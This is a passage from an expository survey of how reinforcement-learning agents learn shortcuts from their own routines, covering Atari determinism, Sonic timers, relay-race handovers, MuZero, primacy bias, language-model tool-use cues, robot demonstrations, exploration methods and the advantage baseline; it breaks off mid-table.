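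### Memorized Atari games

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, so the same moves from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, examined this with the Brute, an algorithm some of them had designed to exploit the determinism. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has experienced. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one.

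They then added *sticky actions*, which gave the game a 25% chance at every time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | The Brute, normal game | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
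| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Machado and colleagues attribute the Brute's success to the games being deterministic. Suau and colleagues add that the policy must be deterministic too. Both conditions are necessary. If the player always makes the same moves, the number of steps taken determines what is on the screen, much as the clock determined the agent's location in "Watch the Time". With random moves, the same step number can go with many different screens, so the policy creates the correlation between step number and screen.

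But the Brute is a poor example of policy confounding. Its designers built the memorization in, whereas a network in a maze learns its shortcut without being designed to. The Brute also keeps its entire history, so it hasn't dropped any variable it needs. With sticky actions, it fails because nearly every history is new to it.

Machado and colleagues trained each algorithm afresh with sticky actions, so DQN's steady scores show that it can learn in a noisy game, not that an agent trained without noise could cope with noise later. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing this. It compared networks that had memorized moves in the deterministic games with networks that had trained with random disturbances. The memorizing networks did better without disturbances, but much worse under several mild kinds of noise.

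### Sonic's timer and Sonic's clouds

There is better evidence that neural networks learn to use clocks by themselves. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for progress to the right, and tested them on 11 new levels. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of the picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner, as well as clouds and other background objects.

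Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined maps from the Atari game Amidar in which enemies near the player seemed to stand out. It found no correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and at best a very weak effect from moving the enemies.

Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. They then trained agents with the scoreboard hidden behind a black rectangle. Average reward on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so these gains are probably not due to chance. The gains suggest that agents that saw the full picture relied on the scoreboard too.

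Random actions would weaken the timer's correlation with Sonic's position, but not the clouds' correlation with his movement. The timer indicates his position only if he keeps a consistent pace. If he dawdles or doubles back at random, he will reach the same spot at different times, so the policy creates much of the timer's correlation. The clouds move backwards whenever Sonic moves forwards, however badly the agent plays, because the game is built that way. Song and colleagues make a similar distinction, attributing the timer's usefulness to determinism and the background's to the side-scrolling design.

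This is the clearest case of a network in a well-known game learning to use a timer that its own policy has made informative. However, the lower reward came on new levels, so it doesn't show the agent failing on an unusual path through a familiar level. The black rectangle also covered the whole scoreboard, so hiding the timer may not explain all of the gain.

In the rest of their experiments, Song and colleagues planted the misleading features themselves. They kept the rules of a task fixed and gave the agent two sets of inputs, f(s) and g(s), both computed from the true state s. The first set stayed the same across levels and the second changed. In the simplest, linear version, an agent trained on one level can do equally well with any mixture

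action = α · (answer based on f) + (1 − α) · (answer based on g),

because both answers are correct on that level. On a new level, g changes, and the second part of the mixture goes wrong. Nothing in the training data favors one α over another, just as nothing on the T-Maze agent's usual routes favors remembering the signal. But g(s) depends on the state in the same way whatever the agent does, so random actions would not break this correlation.

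### A relay race with strangers

Disturbances like ice test an agent in states that its designers chose. Unusual but manageable states can also come from other agents. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), one trained agent controls a simulated robot for a while, and then another takes over. The researchers trained 160 agents to move four kinds of robot, with 10 for each combination of robot and algorithm. From each agent's 200 runs, they kept the 100 with the highest returns and drew five states from each of those runs. The second agent took over from these states, and it counted as failing if the robot fell or the simulator otherwise ended the run early.

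The failure rates below are for pairs of agents trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random.

| Robot | Algorithm | The first agent carries on | A second agent takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
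| Walker2d (two legs) | SAC | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper (one leg) | PPO | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Hopper (one leg) | SAC | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant (four legs) | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The first agents had low failure rates, so the states were manageable. These are therefore large failures of out-of-trajectory generalization in a well-known set of benchmarks. The ant is the exception, probably because a four-legged robot seldom falls over.

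Lan and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorized actions for a small set of states instead of learning general skills such as balance. Each humanoid agent held its upper body in its own fixed posture, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped. An agent that took over from another had to move the robot into the posture it normally used without losing balance.

Suau and colleagues consider this a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agent may rely on features that are informative only in its usual posture. The random-action test gives their interpretation some support. In an agent's own runs, a certain tilt of the torso may always go with a certain position of the legs, and random movements would break that link. But nobody has shown that the networks ignored the torso or any other variable, and the agents may just have had too little practice in other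 postures.

One of Lan and colleagues' measurements supports lack of practice as the explanation. In the humanoid tests, the SAC agents' estimates of future reward averaged about 590 in their usual states. In states taken from other SAC agents, the estimates averaged 305 where the second agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed. By contrast, a T-Maze agent that goes by location alone would estimate +1 at the green goal whichever signal it had seen. The SAC agents' value networks evidently did distinguish the unfamiliar states. This isn't decisive, because SAC chooses actions with a separate network, which could still have failed to respond to the difference.

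Extra practice did help. When Lan and colleagues let SAC agents begin most of their training runs from states that 16 other agents had reached, the failure rate for humanoids taking over from SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. With states from only one other agent, it rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's runs. A method that takes less computation restarts the agent from states in its own past, favoring those where it now expects little reward, and this lowered the rate to 5.8%. The agents still ran in a single posture, but they had learned to return to it. These results don't show whether the failures came from too little practice or from false correlations, because starting from more varied states would both provide practice and break false correlations.

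### A model that is accurate near its own policy

Some agents learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, simulates sequences of actions and predicts the resulting rewards and values, but not what it will observe. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these predictions are accurate for actions that MuZero would rarely choose.

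They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From states that the agents visited, they tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions. For a sequence of h actions, the error in the model's prediction is

| Σ γᵏ r_{t+k} − Σ γᵏ u_k |, where both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1,

r is the reward that the actions really produce, and u is the reward that the model predicts. In all three environments, the error grew as the sequence became less likely under the agent's policy. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policies were becoming less random. Models from early in training also made large errors about the same agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

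These errors limit planning. MuZero normally uses its policy to decide which actions to consider first. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Breakout, planning depended on the guidance at least as much when they supplied the true rules of the game, so errors in the model may not be the main cause there. He and colleagues conclude that the policy both speeds up the search and steers it toward actions for which the model is accurate.

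He and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's training data, which came from MuZero's earlier policies. A random policy would try all sequences about equally often, so the link between unlikely actions and large errors should fade. The policy therefore affects where the model is accurate. He and colleagues did not identify any feature that the model wrongly used or ignored, so the simplest explanation is that the model had too little data on actions the agent seldom took, just as the soccer player never learned what happens when she shoots while injured. MuZero also trains on replayed experience, so keeping old data did not remove these errors.

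### When an agent's own data corrects it

MuZero steers its search away from actions that its model predicts badly, so it avoids errors without correcting them. But acting on an error can also expose it, which is an advantage of learning from one's own behavior.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this advantage by training agents in pairs. The active agent played an Atari game with a variant of DQN. The passive agent had the same kind of network and trained on the same data in the same order, but had no influence on which data were collected. The idea came from a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements developed normal vision.

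The passive agents generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. Ostrovski and colleagues mainly blame mistaken estimates for actions that appear rarely in the data. If the active agent overestimates such an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than it expected, and lowers its estimate. The passive agent may overestimate a different action, which the active agent has no reason to try.

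In a second experiment, the researchers stopped training an agent that already played well and trained a copy of it on the games the original continued to play. The copy started with the same weights, so the data initially came from its own policy, yet in all but the easiest games it soon played much worse than the original. The same happened when they simply trained the copy to predict the returns the original earned. Its predictions were good for the original's usual actions but poor for unusual ones. This resembles the last stage of habit formation in the maze, when PPO's network fits its usual trajectories while its responses elsewhere get worse.

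The cause seems different, though. The passive agents did better relative to the active ones when the active agents took more random actions, so the policy was partly responsible for the gap. But sticky actions, which add noise without introducing new kinds of action, made no substantial difference. The passive agents mostly lacked evidence about alternative actions. Suau and colleagues mention the study as related work and repeat this explanation.

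A passive agent could catch up by collecting some of its own training data. The gap shrank considerably when 10–20% of the data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did.

PPO in the mazes got worse on altered routes even though all of its data came from its own play. Such data can correct an overestimate, because the agent tries the action it overrates and discovers the error. It doesn't correct the habit of going by location in the T-Maze, because that habit leads the agent to nothing new and doesn't reduce its reward on its usual routes. Underestimates can persist in a similar way, because an agent avoids actions that it wrongly considers bad unless it explores.

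### When early data does lasting harm

Good data may not help an agent that has already overfit its early experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its SAC networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered almost a million steps later. The researchers call this tendency to overfit early experience the *primacy bias*.

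Developers wouldn't train an agent this way in practice, but in a less extreme experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step also did badly. A second agent with fresh networks, trained on all the data the first had collected, learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. So the first agent had collected adequate data but could no longer learn from it.

Suau and colleagues suggest that policy confounding may contribute. They hypothesize that the initial random policy creates false correlations, and that the network forms a representation that is hard to change. The random-action test counts against this, because correlations in early data collected with random actions can't owe much to a settled policy. A sample of 100 points will contain many accidental correlations, and a network that trains on it 100,000 times can learn them all.

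The success of the fresh agent also points to a problem in the old network. If the data contained only the T-Maze agent's usual routes, remembering the signal would help a fresh network no more than it helped the old one. Nikishin and colleagues found that periodically resetting some or all of an agent's network, while keeping its replay buffer, improved results in many tasks. With SAC, the average of the middle half of scores on a set of simulated movement tasks rose from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer as well made results much worse. Neither result shows how the agents would behave if something forced them off their usual paths.

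### Shortcuts in language models and robots

Recent work has found habit-like shortcuts in language-model agents. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. In one version, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index but had no bearing on whether a search would help.

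After training, the researchers put the same tag on math problems. The average rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1% on a set of grade-school problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on a harder set. The model's accuracy with and without the tag differed by less than two percentage points on both sets, so a developer who checked only the answers could easily have missed the change. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the search rate by up to 21.7 percentage points and lowered accuracy more noticeably.

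Adding tags that suggested programming to the math questions did not cause a similar rise in needless Python use. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model had learned to use search well but had made little progress with Python. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. The meaning of the tag also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put the programming tags on factual questions, needless searches increased by at most 3.5 points.

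The tags are not an example of policy confounding. The researchers put them in the prompts before the model did anything, so they would still mark factual questions even if the model picked its tools at random. The model's behavior matters only because the model must learn to search before a tag can become a trigger for searching.

The study may still indicate how strong a correlation must be before a network relies on it. For the formatting instruction, the researchers varied the share of cued training questions that called for search. On the harder math problems, the cue increased searches by 21.7 points when the share was 100% and by 11.7 points when it was 80%, but had no effect at 70%. They trained only one model, with one random seed per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain. If something similar holds for correlations that a policy creates, a network might ignore them at first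 and start relying on them as the policy settles. In the simplified T-Maze, the agent's row predicts its signal with probability q, which rises past 80% toward 100%.

Yang and colleagues also nearly eliminated the effect of the search cues in their setting by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary.

In robotics, the misleading cues often come from human demonstrations. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained robot policies that turn camera images and spoken-style instructions into movements. The demonstrations covered two tasks, each recorded from a different camera viewpoint. At test time, the researchers paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. Some robots ignored the instruction and reached for the wrong bowl.

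The correlation between viewpoint and task came from the way people had recorded the demonstrations, since the robot did not choose where the camera was placed and moving its arm at random would not change which viewpoint went with which task. In the driving example, by contrast, the brake light came on because of the driver's own earlier actions.

The study does bear on whether a network will take a shortcut that its data permits, which the theory of policy confounding leaves open. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same data and got very different results. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, never took the shortcut. It became highly susceptible to the shortcut when they replaced the part that processes images and language with the one from a larger robot model. Neither the size of that part nor its general performance predicted how susceptible a model would be.

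They could also estimate a model's susceptibility without running the robot. Let h be the network's internal state when the instruction and the viewpoint conflict. Let c_task be its average state in training examples with the same instruction, and c_cue its average state in examples with the same viewpoint. Their measure is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two internal states. A positive value means that the network's state is closer to what the viewpoint suggests than to what the instruction requires. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, this measure closely tracked how often the robot took the shortcut (a rank correlation of 0.83). Researchers could adapt it to check whether an agent's network follows its location or its memory of the signal.

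Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also traces a robot's behavior to its demonstrations. His method identifies the demonstrations that most influenced the robot's successes and failures, so that developers can remove harmful ones. One setting he studies is demonstration data with spurious correlations. Here too, the data came from people rather than from a robot's settled policy.

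None of these studies of language models and robots isolates a false correlation that the system created through its own behavior during reinforcement learning. Suppose, for example, that a language model learns to begin its reasoning with "Let me look this up" for factual questions and "Let me work this out" for math. After enough training, it might choose its tool based on its opening sentence instead of the question. If someone then assigned the opening sentences at random, the model would search the web for the answer to a math problem whenever its reasoning began with "Let me look this up." Yang and colleagues changed only the tags in the prompt, so their experiment cannot show whether models learn to do this.

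## Do exploration and older data prevent it?

An agent in the T-Maze can forget the signal because its data no longer contain exceptions to its routine. Its designers could add exceptions by making it occasionally act at random, or save the ones it produced early in training. Suau and colleagues tried both, and each worked in some mazes. The results depend on how many exceptions the network is trained on, which can be far fewer than you would expect from the amount of randomness.

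### What a little randomness changes

Take the two-row maze again, where the agent enters the row that matches its signal with probability q. Suppose it normally enters the matching row, but with probability ε it picks a row at random. Half of the random picks match anyway, so

q = 1 − ε/2.

At ε = 0.1, the row still predicts the signal 95% of the time. An agent that remembers the signal earns 1 per episode, and an agent that goes by its row earns 2q − 1 = 1 − ε, or 0.9. Remembering the signal therefore adds ε, or 0.1, per episode.

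Exploration leaves most of the correlation in place but makes the shortcut imperfect. A network that ignores the signal is now wrong on one visit in 20, so training has errors to correct. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) warn in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a policy based on an imperfect correlation can still look optimal if the correlation holds in most of the training data.

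How regularly the exceptions appear also matters. In Suau and colleagues' experiments, PPO learned from batches of 128 steps, enough for 16 eight-step trips. The table applies that batch size to the two-row maze.

| ε | How often the row predicts the signal | Exceptions per 1,000 trips | Gain from remembering the signal | Chance that a batch of 16 trips has no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
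| 0.01 | 99.5% | 5 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 50 | 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 100 | 0.2 | 19% |

At ε = 0.01, the network would usually train on a dozen batches between exceptions, drifting further toward ignoring the signal with each batch.

The lemma behind Proposition 1 depends only on which actions a policy ever takes, so it doesn't capture this difference. Under the lemma, if ε is above zero, an agent that explores at every step needs the signal, but a network learns from a limited number of samples.

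### How long early experience lasts

DQN handled the detours in all three mazes when its replay buffer held 100,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer to 10,000 steps, its return on the ice fell after the exploration phase. Buffer size also affected its performance in Key2Door and Diversion.

The exploration schedule explains why. If the share of random actions fell steadily to zero over the first 20,000 steps, the agent took about 10,000 random actions. At step 100,000, the large buffer still held all of them, making up 10% of its contents. The small buffer had discarded them all by step 30,000.

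A constant exploration rate of 0.1 would supply about the same share of random actions. When Suau and colleagues set the final rate to 0.1 instead of 0 with the small buffer, the agent could again handle the ice. For PPO, they had the environment replace 20% of the agent's actions with random ones, and the agent's return on the ice no longer declined after it settled on a policy.

Even a buffer that never discards anything offers only temporary protection if exploration stops. The 10,000 random actions would be 10% of the data after 100,000 steps but 1% after a million. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) reports a decline of this kind in DQN agents trained to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms from 40 starting situations. Agents that explored for longer earned about the same return in training, but they acted optimally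 in more of the states they could have reached and did better from 40 new starting positions in the same layouts. When training continued for another 500,000 steps after exploration had tapered off, performance from the new positions began to fall.

Changing how the agent samples its buffer prevented the decline. Ordinary replay draws each stored experience with equal probability, so common situations dominate. Weltevrede and colleagues gave each distinct pair of state and action the same probability, and performance from new starts kept improving. In the two-row maze, this method would draw "upper row, purple signal" as often as "upper row, green signal," even if the buffer held only one record of the first, so the correlation would disappear from the training samples. However, the method requires states that recur exactly, which is rare when the input is a stack of video frames.

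They also found that varied data can still help after training on it ends. They froze the earlier layers of trained networks, replaced the last layers, and trained only the new layers on narrow data from an agent's settled routes. The networks regained their earlier performance on new starts, and those first trained on more varied data still did better. Freezing the earlier layers might therefore protect an agent that has already learned to use the signal, although a new last layer could still learn to ignore it.

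### Why random actions failed in Key2Door

The added randomness helped in Diversion and the T-Maze but not in Key2Door. The figures Suau later published for the last cell before the door may explain why. The table presents them as counterexamples, meaning visits to that cell without the key, and compares them with the two-row maze.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Key2Door: visits without the key, per 10,000 | Two-row maze: visits to the wrong row, per 10,000 |
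|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,680 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 690 | 4,000 |
| 70% | 180 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 30 | 2,000 |
| 90% | Fewer than 10 | 1,000 |

If an agent has two possible actions and acts at random 20% of the time, it takes the best action 90% of the time, because half of its random actions are right by chance. This is the case in the last row of the table. At about eight steps per trip, 100,000 steps of training would include at most about a dozen counterexamples.

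They are so rare because a single mistake doesn't produce one. The agent in Suau's version starts at location 2 and has to reach location 6 without going back for the key, so it needs at least four wrong moves. If each has a probability of 0.1, the chance of four in a row is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. In Diversion, by contrast, one wrong move puts the agent in the bottom row, and in the two-row maze one wrong choice at the start is enough. If an exception takes k wrong moves in a row, halving the rate of mistakes makes it about 2ᵏ times rarer.

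This may also explain why DQN with a large buffer succeeded in Key2Door when constant noise did not, even though random actions made up about 10% of the data in both cases. DQN's early random actions came close together, so the agent could wander to the door without the key. A constant rate of 0.1 spreads out the same number of random actions, and the agent corrects most of them at the next step.

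The counts are only a rough guide to the earlier experiments, because their agent started in the first cell and, unlike the agent in Suau's 2025 version, couldn't see whether it had the key.

### What exploration has to vary

To break a shortcut, exploration must make the dropped variable vary while the retained variables stay the same. In the T-Maze, the agent has to reach the same cell after each signal. In Key2Door, it has to reach the last cell both with and without the key. It must also try the relevant actions in each case, or it will not learn that the same action has different results.

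Let Φ(s) be the retained variables, z the dropped one, and b the mixture of policies that produced the training data. Then P^b(z | Φ(s)) has to be noticeably above zero for every value of z that would change the best action.

Visiting many places does not by itself prevent policy confounding. The settled agent in Key2Door walks through nearly the whole corridor on every trip, so a bonus for visiting new cells would do little to change its behavior. The bonus would have to count "location 6 without the key" as a different situation from location 6 with the key. If it were computed from a network's features, and those features already left out the key, it might not distinguish the two either.

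### Rewarding the agent for staying random

An *entropy bonus* rewards an agent for spreading its probability over several actions. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that agents trained to maximize reward plus entropy are robust to certain worst-case disturbances. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) includes a related theorem that, for any set of possible reward functions, there is some reward function for which the entropy-maximizing policy does as well as possible in the worst case. But constructing that reward function requires solving the worst-case problem first.

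These results concern how well a policy performs and do not guarantee that a network will keep the signal. The PPO agents that failed in the mazes already had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01.

A calculation for the two-row maze shows how a bonus could help and why a small one may not. Suppose the agent maximizes expected reward plus α times the entropy of its first choice. If the better row is worth Δ more than the other, it chooses the better row with probability

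1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/α)).

As long as the agent remembers the signal perfectly, it can reach the right goal from either row. Δ is therefore 0, and the agent picks a row at random, so its row is independent of the signal.

Now suppose it begins to go by its row in 2% of its goal choices. The matching row is still worth 1, but the other is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. With α = 0.01, a difference of 0.04 is enough for the agent to choose the matching row 98% of the time. The row then predicts the signal almost perfectly, and the network has even less reason to remember it. With α = 0.1, the agent would choose the matching row only 60% of the time, so the signal would stay useful. (PPO applies its bonus somewhat differently, so the exact numbers don't carry over.)

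A larger bonus is therefore promising when the agent has several equally good routes, but less so in Key2Door, where every step away from the key delays the agent.

### Starting from unusual states

Designers can also separate exploration from the task. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length, during which a separate policy ignores rewards and looks for new states. The main agent takes over where that phase ends and trains only on what happens next. Because this changes only where the agent starts, the method also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

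Their first test used a cross-shaped grid with a goal in the center. Each of the four training tasks had its own background color and starting arm, so an agent taking the shortest routes could tell from the color which way to go. An agent could also move from the end of one arm to the next and see the same color in every arm, but a trained agent had no reason to. PPO learned all four tasks but failed when the background had a new color. It succeeded when the exploration phase was added.

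As in Key2Door, the correlation came partly from the policy and partly from where the designers started the agent. The new color made the test harder than a forced detour, because the agent could never have seen that color in training.

In the two-row maze, a random opening phase could put the agent in either row with equal probability, and every later choice would be the agent's own. Ordinary exploration would need ε = 1 at the first choice to achieve the same balance. A later version of the method clears the agent's memory after the exploration phase, which complicates tasks that require memory. In the T-Maze, this would erase the signal, so the agent could not learn to use it. The designers would have to preserve the signal or show it again.

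### Looking for what the agent doesn't know

Random actions pay no attention to what an agent has already tried. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared them with a more directed method in a 5-by-5 grid. The agents always started in one corner during training and in another corner during the test. One group took random actions with probability ε. The other chose the action with the highest value of

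Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that action there, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action that the agent has tried 10 times gets a bonus 10 times as large as one it has tried 1,000 times.

Both groups quickly learned the best route from the training corner. Over 100 runs, the agents with random exploration did worse from the new corner and varied more, while the others reliably found the best route. These agents stored their values in tables, so they couldn't have dropped a variable. The experiment shows that directed exploration fills gaps in experience, which is necessary for breaking a shortcut but may not be enough.

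For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of disagreement among several value estimates. They also ran several copies of the agent with different amounts of exploration, because a network's estimates may get worse for states that no longer appear often in its training data. On Procgen, a set of video games with varied levels, their method's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of the algorithm it built on. On Crafter, a survival game, it raised the score of another standard algorithm from 4.3% to 11.7%. Neither benchmark tests whether the agents had learned false correlations from their own routines. Disagreement might fail to reveal a shortcut if all the estimates rely on it.

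More exploration doesn't always improve generalization. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, tested several methods in the four-room grid, with 200 training situations and 200 new ones. One method, from Jiang and colleagues, runs DQN with several levels of exploration in parallel. It explored more of the possible states and actions than DQN with Explore-Go, but it did worse in the new situations and its value estimates were less accurate. Raising the weight of DQN's exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 had a similar result.

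They suggest that the extra data taught the network some wrong values. DQN's training target for an action is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If exploration takes the agent to a strange state and then on to another, it may never learn what the best action in the first would have achieved. The target then relies on a guess. In Key2Door, for example, an agent might often wander to the door without the key but seldom walk back for it. Its estimate of the value of turning around would then depend on estimates for a whole series of rarely visited states.

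With Explore-Go, the agent tries to complete the task from the unusual state, so it can learn the value of turning around. The method improved performance in new situations for both DQN and PPO, and in a first-person navigation task in a labyrinth. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the trade-off between visiting more states and estimating values accurately. They also did not test the method in the mazes of Suau and colleagues, where a test would show more directly whether it prevents policy confounding.

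### Deliberate experiments

An agent could also explore to test a specific causal hypothesis, such as whether the reward depends on its row or on the signal. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose a strategy for this in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*. They found that many algorithms, including some with proofs of efficient learning, learn false correlations when they explore too little. Their method avoided such errors better than existing ones in a range of tasks.

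Agents can even learn how to experiment from watching an expert. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables, whose links changed from episode to episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable.

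In the training episodes, variable D never affected variable E. In the test, D either had the strongest influence on E or lay on the path to E from the variable that did. The agent still experimented, discovered the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. In a version with 10 variables, five of them relevant at a time, it also chose the right experiments for combinations it had never seen. Observing the variables during the test without experimenting was not enough.

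Lampinen and colleagues stress that these were small systems and that the training data contained an expert's experiments. An agent that learns only from its own routine has no such examples. Experiments also can't recover information that is no longer available. An agent that has forgotten the signal after sliding across the ice can't recover it by experimenting, because reaching a goal ends the episode.

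Even if the information is available, an agent trained for reward may stop checking it. Suppose a sign near the goals in the two-row maze repeats the signal, and reading it reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that reads the sign earns 0.9, while one that relies on its row instead earns 1 − ε. Checking gives a higher reward only if ε is greater than 0.1. The agent loses its incentive to check as its routine becomes more reliable, much as it lost its incentive to remember.

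### What exploration costs

Random actions lower the reward during training. If the environment replaces 20% of actions with random ones, 83% of eight-step trips will contain at least one random action. Explore-Go doesn't disturb the agent's own trips, but the agent doesn't train on the steps spent exploring. With PPO, Explore-Go also requires training a second agent to explore.

Some exploratory actions are too dangerous to try. Suau and colleagues note that in safety-critical applications an agent has to stay within set limits. Designers can let the agent explore more freely in a simulator, or vary the simulator itself, but this helps only if the simulator reproduces the situations that matter.

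Noise can also change which policy is best. Suau and colleagues point to the cliff-walking problem in Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Suppose the path passes 10 cells at the edge, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for a fall. If the agent has four moves and takes a random one 10% of the time, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge at each of those cells and will fall on about 22% of its trips. A path one row farther from the edge takes only two extra steps, so it becomes better once the rate of random actions exceeds roughly 1%.

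DQN can still learn that the edge path is best for an agent that doesn't act at random, though it will fall while learning this. If the noise is part of the environment, as in the PPO experiment, the agent learns the best policy for the noisy environment and may keep taking the longer path after the designers remove the noise.

Designers can safely switch off exploration if they also stop training, because the network's weights no longer change. But if the agent keeps learning after deployment without exploring, its routine trips will gradually fill the replay buffer, and it can form the habit even if it passed every detour test beforehand.

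## Can the learning rule prevent it without broader data?

Exploration reduces reward and old data eventually runs out, so it would be useful if an agent could keep a good representation while training only on its own routine. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau argues that the advantage, a standard part of many algorithms, already helps with this. The advantage changes how strongly the agent learns from each situation in its data, without adding new ones.

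### Two ways to weight an experience

PPO is a *policy gradient* method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest. That direction is

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a)],

where E is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. In practice, the agent estimates this average from a batch of experience, so each recorded action gets a push in proportion to its return. If all returns are positive, every action the agent tries gets a push in its favor, and good actions win only because their pushes are larger or more frequent.

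Most implementations therefore subtract a *baseline*, a number that doesn't depend on the action. The usual choice is the state's value V(s), which gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Now an action becomes more likely only if it did better than the policy's average in that state.

A network normally estimates V, and it may have dropped a variable. Suau therefore defines the advantage under a representation Φ as

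A_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)),

where V(Φ(s)) is the average value of the class [s], weighted by visits as before. Q still depends on the full state because the agent measures it from the rewards it receives. If it walks to the door without the key, it gets nothing, whether or not its network reads the key.

### Why routine actions get small advantages

Let p be the probability of one particular state-action pair among all the pairs that share the same value of Φ. Let Q̃ be the average Q-value of the other pairs, weighted by how often they occur. The value under the representation is then

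V(Φ(s)) = p · Q(s, a) + (1 − p) · Q̃.

Subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives Suau's Theorem 1:

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − p) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

The second factor is the pair's margin over the alternatives. The first factor shrinks toward zero as the pair becomes routine.

Suau illustrates this with Key2Door. In his version, the agent sees its location and whether it has the key, each step costs 0.01, and reaching the door earns +1 with the key and 0 without it. Suppose the value estimate uses only the location. These are the figures for an agent that moves at random and is now at location 6, the last cell before the door:

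| Situation and move | Share of pairs at location 6 | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, right | 0.416 | 1 | 0.305 |
| Key, left | 0.416 | 0.662 | −0.033 |
| No key, right | 0.084 | 0 | −0.695 |
| No key, left | 0.084 | 0.038 | −0.657 |

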